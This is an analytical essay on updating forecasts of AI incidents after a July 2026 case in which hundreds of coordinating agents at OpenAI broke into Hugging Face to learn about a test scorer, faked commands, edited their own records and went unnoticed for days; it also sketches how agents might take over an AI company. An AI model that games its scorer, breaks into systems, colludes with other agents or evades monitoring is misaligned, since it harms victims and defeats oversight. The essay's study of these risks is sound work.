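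Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) pointed out in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* that a probability cannot exceed 100%. The European figure of 1.22 is an expected number of accidents rather than a probability. In the constant-rate model, it corresponds to a 70% chance of at least one accident (1 − e^(−1.22)). If Fukushima counts as one accident instead of three, the chance falls to 46%.

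Escobar Rangel and Lévêque did count it as one. They used a list of ten accidents between 1959 and 2011 in which a reactor core melted at least partly, and estimated the rate with and without Fukushima in four ways:

| Model | Meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, without Fukushima | With Fukushima | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate, accident record only | 6.2 | 6.7 | +8% |
| Constant rate with a gamma prior | 4.1 | 4.4 | +8% |
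| Rate that follows a steady time trend | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 times as high |
| Rate that drifts, with recent accidents weighted most | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times as high |

The gamma prior in the second row is Gamma(1, 10,000 reactor-years), based on an American safety study from 1990. The update follows the same rule as in the AI example. Fukushima raised the accident count, which includes the one accident in the prior, from 10 to 11, while another year of operation added slightly to the reactor-years. Fukushima therefore changed the estimate about as much as the July break-in changes that of the forecaster with the firmer prior.

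In the third model, the accident rate fell by about 11% a year as reactors became safer. An accident in 2011 was much less likely under that trend than under a constant rate, so it raised the estimate more.

The fourth model reduces the weight of old data every year. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated that data keeps 81% of its weight from one year to the next, so by 2010 Chernobyl had less than 1% of its original weight. Fukushima then outweighed the nine earlier accidents combined by roughly forty to one, which explains the size of the jump. (The paper's abstract describes the jump as a factor of ten, but the figures in its results give 44.) They argue that a large increase is justified because the disaster revealed general weaknesses. In the 1980s, for example, researchers had documented waves of more than ten metres in the area, and neither the operator nor the regulator acted on this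 evidence.

A constant rate is a poor description of reactors that changed so much over 50 years, and the statistical test rejected independence. But the 44-fold increase depends heavily on a single accident. With 433 reactors in operation, the new rate implies a 57% chance of a meltdown somewhere in the world in the following year, up from about 2%. After that, the estimate would fall by nearly a fifth for each year without a meltdown. A forecaster who used this model would be alarmed after every accident and calm again within about a decade.

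The choice of starting estimate can matter far more than an 8% revision. *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents* (Bizet and Lévêque, 2016) shows a hundredfold gap between two estimates for a fleet of 400 reactors. Past accidents imply one major accident every 25 years, while engineers' safety assessments imply one every 2,500 years.

Forecasters of AI incidents have a better reason to discount old data than nuclear analysts do, because reactors operate for decades while AI companies replace their leading models within months. But discounting old data leaves these forecasters with almost no data, so one new incident can multiply their estimate.

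### Early by the calendar and early on the scale of capability

Two forecasters can agree that an incident came two years early and draw opposite conclusions about how much time is left. Suppose a forecaster rates the hacking skill of leading models at 40 points in July 2026 and expects it to rise by 10 points a year. The forecaster thinks that agents will start breaking into other companies at 60 points, in mid-2028, and could take control of an AI company at 80 points, in mid-2030. Then agents break into a company in July 2026. What this means depends on how skilled those agents turn out to be:

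| | Original forecast | Agents were already at 60 | Agents were only at 40 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First break-in | mid-2028 | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Skill reaches 80 | mid-2030 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Time between the two | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years |

If the agents were already at 60, the incident came earlier than expected but at the expected level of capability. Capability rose faster than the forecaster thought, so every forecast that depends on it should move to an earlier date. The estimate of two years left to respond is also optimistic, because it assumes that capability will now rise at the old pace.

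If the agents were only at 40, the incident was early on both scales. Agents needed less skill to misbehave than expected, though they had not progressed any faster. In that case, companies and governments have four years between the first break-in and the dangerous level in which they can study weaker agents.

The forecaster gets the two extra years only if the dangerous level stays at 80. Someone who set the level for break-ins 20 points too high may also have set the level for taking control of a company 20 points too high. Lowering that second level to 60 brings the date forward to mid-2028, which again leaves two years.

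An incident can also come earlier than expected because of greater exposure, with no change in the agents' skill or the skill required. If companies run ten times as many agents as the forecaster assumed, rare behaviour will appear sooner. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym in July. The benchmark's creators estimated that roughly 30–40% of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, and most of the agents active on the message board had been given such tasks. Agents therefore had unusually many chances to look for a way to cheat.

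### Whether the July break-in was early

The best evidence that the agents' hacking skill was foreseeable comes from *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI published the day after OpenAI admitted its role. The attack required at least three previously unknown security flaws. Epoch cites five independent sets of tests in which leading models had already found flaws in real software and turned them into working attacks. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, for example, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated corporate network, a task the institute thought would take human experts several working days.

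Epoch also found that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend on its own index of hacking skill. A forecaster who extrapolated from older models at the start of 2026 would therefore have expected this level of skill later, and should count the break-in as coming at an earlier date than expected. A forecaster who had read the test results of the following months should have updated before the break-in.

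Epoch AI treated the agents' decision to attack as a separate matter, although it mentioned a precedent. Someone at the UK institute had accidentally given a model an impossible security task, and the model tried to get into the testing system itself, which set off an alert. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the model did respond to the same kind of task in the same way as the agents.

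A week after OpenAI's announcement, Helen Toner wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that it was an "open secret" among AI developers that people had long expected such an incident and that nobody knew how to prevent one. Toner directs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, so she is well placed to know what developers expected. But expecting an incident eventually is compatible with its happening on almost any date. The forecaster with the Gamma(1, 2) prior gives a 91% chance of an incident within 20 years and only a 20% chance of one within six months. That forecaster could truthfully say in July that the break-in was long expected and that it came early.

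Her claim that nobody knows how to prevent such incidents matters more for the rate at which they occur. If it is true, the rate will keep rising as companies run more agents, regardless of what anyone expected.

The agents' coordination is more likely to have come early relative to their capability. *Global Swarming*, a post on the American politics blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, paraphrases Cotra as saying that this behaviour came earlier in the "intelligence trajectory" than she had imagined. In her own post, Cotra is surprised by the scale of the coordination but does not compare it with the intelligence she thought it would need. She came closer to making that comparison in the interview, where she placed the agents in an "interesting middle ground" because they did very sophisticated things but did not try to hide them from people.

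The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, was more explicit about his own mistake. He had doubted that AIs could sustain a conspiracy, since people can read their reasoning and a single agent could expose the others. He then learned that "subhuman AIs", as he called them, had got away with one for three months. This counts as a surprise about capability because Patel had thought that even far more intelligent systems would struggle to do it.

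Some evidence suggests that less capable models would not have done the same. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that, according to OpenAI, earlier models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up. The newer ones kept going. That could be because they were more skilled, but Cotra said in the interview that training had made them very persistent even when a task looked impossible. If persistence was the main difference, forecasters need to know how companies are training their models, as well as how skilled the models are, to predict the next incident.

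Lawyers, Guns & Money argues that, if anything, it is lucky that a clumsy attempt revealed the behaviour before agents become better at covering their tracks. Cotra partly agrees. When Patel suggested that people should think now about what they might otherwise first hear of in 2028, she replied, "We have more time now to develop remediations than we will then." But she thinks that within six months leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, unauthorised operation inside an AI company. If she is right, the warning came earlier than people expected but still left very little time.

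### The comparison with *AI 2027*

Some people measure events against a published scenario instead of their own forecast. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain builds models that automate its research and become superhuman by the end of 2027. Before the July break-in, an article on a little-known site, *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, claimed that safety problems were running 12 to 18 months ahead of the scenario while capabilities were roughly on track. The break-in made that claim look stronger.

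The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. The break-in came fifteen months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, the world would have covered about ten months of the story by then, reaching early February 2026. Even if real progress had matched the scenario's pace from February 2026 onwards, the world would have reached only about mid-March 2026 in the story.

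At that point in the story, OpenBrain is using a model called Agent-1. It is good at hacking, and in a few staged demonstrations it hides evidence that it failed so that it gets better ratings, but it causes no extreme incidents in normal use. Agent-4, which works against its developers while pretending to obey them, appears in the second half of 2027. If the July attack corresponds to Agent-4, it came at least a year early by the calendar and about 16 months early on the scenario's scale of progress.

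That match is doubtful. Astral Codex Ten, whose author co-wrote the scenario, cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. In the transcripts that Cotra and her colleagues studied, the agents hardly thought about people. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, which makes them more like a reckless and well-organised Agent-1 than like Agent-4. On that reading, the scenario's account of 2026 should have included a large incident, but the attack does not show that the scenario's most dangerous stage has arrived early.

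In a reply published on Second Thoughts, one of the graders says that AI companies' revenue is ahead of the scenario, although overall progress is behind. Revenue is a rough measure of how much people use AI, so exposure may be growing faster than expected while capability grows more slowly. Incidents among customers would then come earlier than expected. This explains less about the July incident, which happened while the agents were taking an internal test.

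The scenario also gives a single date for each event, with no range, so it doesn't show how surprising an earlier or later date would be. Its authors say the advances they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, so a difference of a year would not refute them. They also kept revising their dates. According to FutureSearch, which worked on the accompanying timelines forecast, in April 2026 two of them moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, partly because the length of task that AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Those April forecasts are the right ones for judging whether the July attack surprised them.

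## Severity: an incident that is worse or milder than expected

A forecaster who had predicted the exact week of the Hugging Face attack could still have been surprised by what the agents did. Severity surprise compares an incident with the severity distribution, which gives the probability of each level of seriousness if an incident occurs. The fact that an incident occurred already counts towards the arrival rate, so it should not count again as evidence of severity.

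The distribution should also cover only the incidents a forecaster would hear about. Companies seldom announce minor ones, so the typical published incident is worse than the typical incident. A forecaster who uses the distribution of all incidents will find nearly every published one worse than expected.

### Five meanings of "severe"

People who call an incident severe may mean that the agents did something difficult, that they did something nobody wanted, that many agents were involved, that they hid what they did, or that the people in charge failed to notice. Each of these is relevant to different beliefs about AI risk.

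Two invented incidents can be scored from 0 to 10 on each count. In incident A, a tester tells an agent to attack a copy of a company's network. The agent beats defences that no AI had beaten before and briefly goes outside the test. In incident B, hundreds of agents with modest skills trade forbidden notes for months and delete the traces without staff noticing.

| Dimension | Belief it bears on most | A | B |
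| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability shown | When AI will be able to do serious damage | 9 | 1 |
| Propensity shown | What agents do when nobody has asked them to | 1 | 3 |
| Scale | How much one failure can involve | 2 | 3 |
| Concealment | Whether records of an agent's work are reliable | 0 | 4 |
| Failure of oversight | Whether the company would catch the next incident | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | 15 | 15 |

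After A, the forecaster should expect dangerous hacking ability sooner but keep roughly the same view of the company's monitoring. After B, the forecaster should change their view of the monitoring instead and leave the hacking forecast roughly as it was. A forecaster who hears only that the total severity was 15 can't tell which belief to change. A total can also hide a surprise completely if the incident was much worse than expected on one dimension and much milder on another.

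Adding up the scores also ignores how the dimensions interact. For example, a failure of oversight looks worse when concealment is low, because monitoring that misses agents making no effort to hide is poor. If the agents were hiding, monitoring may have missed them only because they were good at it.

### How one incident can change the chance of a disaster

Even with a single score, the choice of model matters a great deal. Suppose every incident gets a score of at least 1, and scores above 100 are the disasters that the forecaster worries about most. In a Pareto distribution with minimum 1, the chance that an incident exceeds x is x^(−α). The exponent α determines how quickly severe incidents become rare. The forecaster doesn't know α and gives it a Gamma(4, 2) prior, which has a mean of 2. The update works as follows:

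1. With a Gamma(a, b) prior, the chance of exceeding x, averaged over the possible exponents, is (b / (b + ln x))^a. For x = 100 this is (2 / 6.61)^4 = 0.84%.
2. An incident of severity s has density α × s^(−α−1). Multiplying the prior by this gives Gamma(a + 1, b + ln s).
3. The new chance comes from putting these values into the first formula. After an incident of severity 20 it is (5.00 / 9.60)^5 = 3.8%.

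The table adds a second forecaster, whose prior has the same mean but is much firmer.

| Incident observed | Chance that the next exceeds 100, prior Gamma(4, 2) | Same, prior Gamma(40, 20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | 0.84% | 0.025% |
| Severity 1.2 | 0.34% | 0.022% |
| Severity 20 | 3.8% | 0.056% |

One incident changes the first forecaster's estimate so much because the probability of an extreme incident depends very heavily on the exponent. One incident in 10,000 exceeds a severity of 100 if α is 2, compared with one in 100 if α is 1. A forecaster who was certain that α was 2 would keep an estimate of 0.01% whatever happened. Most of the first forecaster's initial 0.84% comes from the possibility that α is much lower than 2, and a severe incident is direct evidence of that. An incident of severity 20 lowers this forecaster's mean estimate of α from 2 to 1.

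An incident can also be worse than expected and still lower the estimated chance of a disaster. The first forecaster expects half of all incidents to score below about 1.5, but any score below 2.4 lowers their estimate. An incident of severity 2 lowers it to 0.68%.

The prior affects the estimate more than the incident does. Before the incident, the two forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of more than 30, although both had a mean exponent of 2. An incident of severity 20 multiplies one estimate by 4.5 and the other by 2.2. A forecaster could make the prior less arbitrary by scoring past cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. Scoring all of them would give a forecaster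 a prior about as firm as the second forecaster's, though not necessarily with the same mean.

The scale is also arbitrary. If the forecaster had scored the same incident at 5 instead of 20, the chance of a disaster would be 1.6%, and at 50 it would be 5.6%. Counting agents requires no judgement, but the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. With the first prior, an attack by 700 agents raises the chance that the next incident involves more than 100 agents from 0.84% to 12%.

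The Pareto form is also an assumption. It extrapolates from moderate incidents to disasters without accounting for anything that might stop an incident from growing, such as staff shutting the agents down. The model is useful for showing why a severe first incident can justify a large revision, but its 3.8% figure isn't a reliable estimate.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI first planned to give the outside investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. Wijk and colleagues ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, most of them fragments of files. They interviewed nine researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They could not run the internal prototype behind roughly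 95% of the agents in the attack. (GPT-5.6 Sol was behind the rest.)

To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find out who had written them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of activity on the board. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, and the sample includes only those that used the board, so its percentages don't describe OpenAI's agents in general.

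Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. They warn that its summaries may have been too charitable about the agents' deceptions or exaggerated how impressive the agents were, and they could not rule out that it lied. Such errors could make the incident look milder or worse than it was.

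The roughly 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly took part.

**Capability.** Groups of dozens or hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the program that scored their test. The investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved some of the results, even with a long run. For example, agents rigged their own submissions so that information about the scorer would reach the board after the agents had stopped running. Other projects had not succeeded by 13 July. Agents built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to break into, but the investigators never saw them get the test to use those versions.

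**Propensity.** Within four hours of setting up the board, the agents had confirmed a general method for working out the correct answer to any task. They believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not found the answer in the intended way, so they spent days looking for ways to disguise the cheating. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so simply submitting the answers would have worked.

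The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for around 60. An AI made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, but ethical doubts rarely stopped the others. Three to six agents considered telling a human, but none did.

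How far this generalises depends on the cause. Some people suspect that being tested on hacking primed the models to hack. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that her team had found no particular evidence for this. She also said OpenAI had described an agent that also broke out and cheated when given an impossible biology task, which is some evidence that a task being impossible matters more than its subject. She added that nobody has run the experiment that would settle the question.

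In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, though they might have missed subtler ones. Agents also tried to edit their past records, apparently without success. Their stated aim was always to fool the scorer, and there were only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide anything from people, so the concealment was milder than it might have been.

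This is only mildly reassuring. In the interview, Cotra argued that the agents got their idea of the scorer from a paper about the benchmark. If that paper had said that people check for cheating, she thinks the agents would probably have worked just as hard at deceiving people. Nobody can test this on the prototype because OpenAI has blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

OpenAI missed an attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents that were barely trying to hide from its staff, which is a worse sign about its oversight than missing a stealthy attack. According to the timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI's alert of 19 July was set off by agents in a separate run, which had found keys that the earlier group left behind, rather than by the attack itself. The investigation did not cover this failure of oversight.

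### What Cotra had wrong

Cotra's post about the investigation lists five things that she was "very wrong about going in". The first was the number of agents.

The second was how much the agents communicated. She had read that they were leaving notes for one another, and thought this might be a garbled description of the summaries that an agent writes for its own use. She found several message boards. The agents had set up another board five hours before the main one, but it didn't catch on. They also communicated in at least two places on the open internet.

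Third, she had thought they attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers.

The fourth was what she calls "peer altruism". Agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the others, and they pressured one another to volunteer. Many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer, so they had less to lose than it appears. The agent that came up with one of these experiments backed out of a riskier version when its own turn came. According to the investigators, an OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to cooperate in some situations, which might explain part of this behaviour.

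Fifth, she had not expected agents to tamper with their own records. The investigators discovered this on their second-to-last day.

The five surprises on Cotra's list concern scale, propensity and concealment rather than how good a single agent is at hacking, so a forecaster who is surprised by the same things has little reason to change a forecast of that skill. They mostly correct what she believed about this incident after reading the July reports. She does not list what she would have predicted in June, though she says separately that the attack was far more severe than she expected.

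### "More than 50% of the way"

Cotra also wrote that, compared with the cheating that people knew about six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far the incident had moved from a single agent editing a test so that its own code passes towards a group of agents seizing power, not the probability of a takeover.

Any such distance needs a scale. Her post names the number of agents, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their goals are, and how deceptive they are. Two of these are easy to put into numbers if one invents an endpoint:

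| | Earlier cheating | July attack | Takeover (invented) | Share of the way, by difference | Share of the way, by ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents involved | 1 | 700 | 100,000 | 0.7% | 57% |
| Time spent on one plan | 10 minutes | 5 days | 1 year | 1.4% | 61% |

The last column treats every doubling as an equal step. She is right on that scale, but on an ordinary scale the agents have barely started. The percentage also depends on how many agents a takeover would need. If it needed 10 million, 700 agents would be 41% of the way there, counting in doublings.

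Equal steps on the scale might not be equally difficult. Going from seven agents to 700 may take little more than a shared place to leave messages. After that, the agents would have to hide from people who are looking for them and keep control of a company while it replaces its models. Those steps may be much harder, or they may become easy as models improve. The scale also leaves out how people respond.

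Readers of the post asked how a takeover would happen. One listed possibilities such as a biological weapon or a sudden robot coup, and thought most of them would be out of reach for the next six months. Cotra explained on 30 August that she had in mind a takeover that starts inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation there, then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more of its work to AI, and governments would come to depend on the result. Her six-month estimate was for agents becoming able to take the first step, not for a takeover. That answers the objection about timing but makes the 50% harder to interpret, because most of the route she describes comes after that step.

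Another reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description, since the system might just have been trying very hard to finish its task. That motive would be less sinister, but Cotra's scenario doesn't require a sinister one. In the interview, she imagined a hidden operation that begins as an attempt to cheat on impossible tasks.

Her starting point is also less certain than it looks. She compares July with the typical case of cheating that companies or researchers had disclosed. But she mentioned in the interview that METR had already seen an agent spend hours trying to break into METR's systems to restart a service it had accidentally crashed, and OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Some of the apparent jump therefore happened in smaller steps that the public had not heard about.

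Her judgement is convincing as a ranking, because the July attack went far beyond the earlier cases in scale, cooperation and ambition. But "more than 50%" should not go into a forecast, because it depends on a choice of measurement scale that she never states.

### How the July picture changed by August

Early accounts described a smaller and simpler incident. Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that during OpenAI's tests "one of its AI models" had broken into Hugging Face. The following week, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that a group of models had broken in to steal the answers to a benchmark. After the August reports, Platformer's columnist wrote that he had been wrong about the motive since the attack.

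The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* appeared between the disclosure and the August reports. It described an internal model that had teamed up with GPT-5.6 Sol, and argued that little about the hack was new. That view was defensible for the capability shown, but much less so for scale and cooperation once the investigators had published. A forecaster who had accepted the argument in July therefore needed to recheck which dimensions it had covered.

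Suppose a forecaster using the model above scored the incident at 5 in July and 20 in August. The estimated chance that the next incident exceeds 100 would rise from 1.6% to 3.8%. If the forecaster had thought in July that an investigation was equally likely to leave the score at 5 or raise it to 20, the July estimate should have been 2.7%, the average of the two. Forecasters don't have to wait for the full report, but they should average over what it might contain instead of treating the first account as complete. If first accounts usually understate severity, the first estimate should already include part of the increase.

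Forecasters should be especially careful with early statements that investigators found no sign of something. The transcripts available during the first two visits held only about 30% of the relevant activity, and an early search for deception missed the faked commands. Cotra said that before the third visit her team could not tell whether the agents' talk of holds and vetoes was real coordination or "weird play-acting". If a forecaster gives tampering a 20% probability, and a search would detect it half the time if it had occurred, a clean result lowers the estimate only to 11%.

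## Observed harm: what damage was done, and what its absence shows

Much of what outsiders know about the damage at Hugging Face comes from searches that found none. On 16 July Hugging Face had no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small apps hosted by users on the platform), and it had checked that its published software was clean. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security expert Schneier (2026), reprinted the summary of the company's longer timeline, which also covered customers' data. The agents had opened five customer datasets, all of which seemed to be connected with the test, and had read some operational records of search queries.

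In its technical report, OpenAI gave a longer list of what its agents had reached. The table combines the two companies' accounts.

| | What the agents did | What the companies reported as unharmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers' content on Hugging Face | Opened five datasets and read some search records | All other models, datasets, Spaces and packages |
| Hugging Face's code | Downloaded four private repositories and changed a private one | The software it publishes |
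| Hugging Face's systems | Ran code on 41 production workers, collected credentials and gained administrator-level access | Databases (no bulk copying or changes found) |
| Other companies | Used a stranger's account on a storage platform and took over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal | Modal's own platform |
| OpenAI | Took administrator control of internal systems and caused an outage on 4 July | Customer data and products |

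The entry on databases covers only the machines and logs that Hugging Face examined. Dubach warns against treating such a finding as proof that no data left the company.

Both companies also had to do extensive cleanup. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced credentials, while OpenAI rebuilt a whole cluster and shut down the family of models responsible. These steps could repair most of the damage, but nobody can undo the copying of Hugging Face's private code.

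Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. If he is right, the amount of damage had only limited influence on how alarmed people were.

### Pueyo's question

*The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (Pueyo, 2026) asks whether people should be more scared because an AI did what pessimists had long feared, or feel safer because everyone survived.

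His reasons for more concern included how far the agents went to reach a narrow goal and the days that passed before anyone noticed. As a reason for less concern, he suggested that if someone had told the agents to succeed by any means, the theft could even count as restraint, since they destroyed nothing. That reason is weaker now because the outside investigators found no such instruction.

The damage alone can't settle the question, because there are at least three explanations for why it was low.

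The barriers may have held. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and removed the agents, and its systems blocked some of what they tried, including one GPT-5.6 agent's request for a wider set of production secrets. OpenAI's barriers did much worse, since the company did not recognise its own agents' attack until a week after it ended.

Alternatively, the agents may not have been trying to cause harm. They were mostly looking for information about the program that scored their test, and breaking servers would not have helped them get it. But agents can do damage without intending to. Their heavy use of OpenAI's internal package store caused the outage on 4 July.

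The third possibility is luck. Agents planted a doctored copy of a trusted software image in that same store, and a test machine that later fetched it could have run their code automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. The agents also left results from Hugging Face's servers, including temporary credentials, in a dataset that was public at the time, where a criminal could have found them.

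### A worked example with three explanations

Suppose a forecaster considers three situations before learning how much damage an attack did. In the first, the barriers are strong enough to prevent serious harm in almost any attack. In the second, the barriers are weak but the agents gain nothing by doing damage. In the third, the barriers are weak and the agents' plans could easily do serious damage, so avoiding it depends on luck. The forecaster gives these prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

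Then the forecaster learns that the harm was low. She multiplies each prior by the chance of low harm in that situation, which gives 0.38, 0.36 and 0.06. These add up to 0.80, and dividing each product by 0.80 gives the new probabilities. The forecaster next learns that the operator failed to notice the attack for days, and repeats the calculation.

| | Prior | Chance of low harm | After low harm | Chance that the operator misses the attack for days | After both |
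| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong barriers | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| No aim of harm | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Luck | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

Low harm by itself is evidence against luck, but it hardly helps us choose between the first two explanations, because both made low harm very likely. The operator's failure is better evidence for choosing between them, because it lowers the probability of strong barriers from nearly a half to 15%.

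The 0.1 assumes that an operator with strong barriers would rarely miss an attack. A forecaster who counts the victim's security team as one of the barriers might use 0.3 instead, since the victim can stop an attack that the operator has missed. The updated probability of strong barriers would then be 35%.

We can use the same inputs to estimate the chance that the next attack does serious harm. If the next agents resemble the last ones, the chances of harm in the three situations stay at 5%, 10% and 70%. If the next agents have plans that would do damage unless something stopped them, the 10% rises to 70%, so both situations with weak barriers have a 70% chance of harm.

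| Chance that the next attack does serious harm | Before | After low harm | After both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents like the last ones | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Agents with more damaging plans | 44% | 39% | 60% |

With these inputs, the answer to Pueyo is that people should be slightly less afraid of a repeat and considerably more afraid of agents with different aims. Learning that the harm was low reduced the second estimate by only five points, while the evidence about why it was low raised that estimate by 21. The reason for the low harm matters more than the low harm itself because strong barriers would still protect people from agents with different aims, whereas harmless aims protect people only until a task gives the agents worse ones.

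### How people judge near misses

People often don't ask why an incident caused no harm. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager was rated about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and lower after a failure, even though chance had helped to save the mission in the near miss.

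In a further experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave participants data about the chance of failure, and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. The researchers distinguish the risk that people feel from the probability they calculate. In their analysis, a near miss lowers the felt risk without necessarily changing the calculated probability. A forecaster could therefore leave a written estimate unchanged after a harmless incident and still act as if the danger had fallen.

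How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied this using hazards such as hurricanes and a storm threatening an oil rig. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. The researchers call the first kind resilient and the second vulnerable, but an article published by AIHA, an American workplace health and safety association, points out that these are mostly two ways of seeing the same event.

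In the July 2026 incident, the agents opened five datasets related to their test, and the published software was clean. They also went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. A reader who hears only about the datasets and the clean software will probably feel safer than one who hears only about the access.

Some people lean towards one reading whatever the event. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-question scale of this tendency, built using responses from 298 people recruited online. The scale helped to predict how people responded to a disaster scenario. Writing for the disaster-prevention site PreventionWeb, near-miss researchers said they did not yet know which reading a group adopts when its members disagree and have to decide together. That matters for AI companies,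 where a group usually decides whether to restart a test.

### Outcome bias

A mild outcome also makes the decisions before it look better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions.

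Across the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and the failed version higher in 9%. The rest were ties, partly because each student saw both versions and many remembered their earlier answer. A sample of 20 is small, but the researchers found the same bias in their other experiments, even though participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count.

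OpenAI made at least two decisions that need to be judged by what it knew at the time. Its on-call staff let the test run continue after the alert of 27 June, and the company restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The number of datasets Hugging Face later lost does not change what OpenAI knew on those dates. A forecaster can check for outcome bias by imagining that the agents had wiped the whole platform and asking whether the two decisions would then look worse.

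If they would, that isn't always a mistake. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be evidence of what the decision maker knew when the person judging has no better source. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in June, so they can learn a little from the outcome. They should give it less weight as the company releases its records.

### Scoring an event by what could have followed

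Nuclear regulators have a way of scoring events that gives no credit for a lucky outcome. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run an accident precursor programme, which scores events at American reactors by their conditional probability of core damage. Core damage means that the fuel overheats and starts to break down, and the score is the chance that this would have happened, given what went wrong. The analysts work from a model of the plant that sets out the chains of failures leading to core damage, with a probability for each failure:

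1. They mark as failed everything that failed in the event.
2. They leave everything else at its usual probability of failure, including backups that worked on the day.
3. They calculate the probability that the remaining failures would also have happened and damaged the core.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply. Its emergency generators fail to start 2% of the time, and when that happens, operators fail to restore power in time in 5% of cases. The event scores 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 even if the generators started normally, because the analysts treat a backup that worked as one that might have failed.

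An event counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. For a fault that goes unnoticed for months, the analysts calculate how much it added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel down to a thin inner liner. No accident followed and nobody was hurt, but the commission estimated that the fault had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

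To do the same for AI, analysts would first need to agree on an outcome to measure, such as tampered software reaching Hugging Face's users. For agents with the access they had on 13 July, an analyst might estimate a 5% chance that an agent tries to tamper with published software, a 20% chance that code review misses the change, and a 30% chance that nobody catches it before users download it. The score would be 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.3%. If the task had made tampering useful, so that an agent was sure to try, the score would be 6%.

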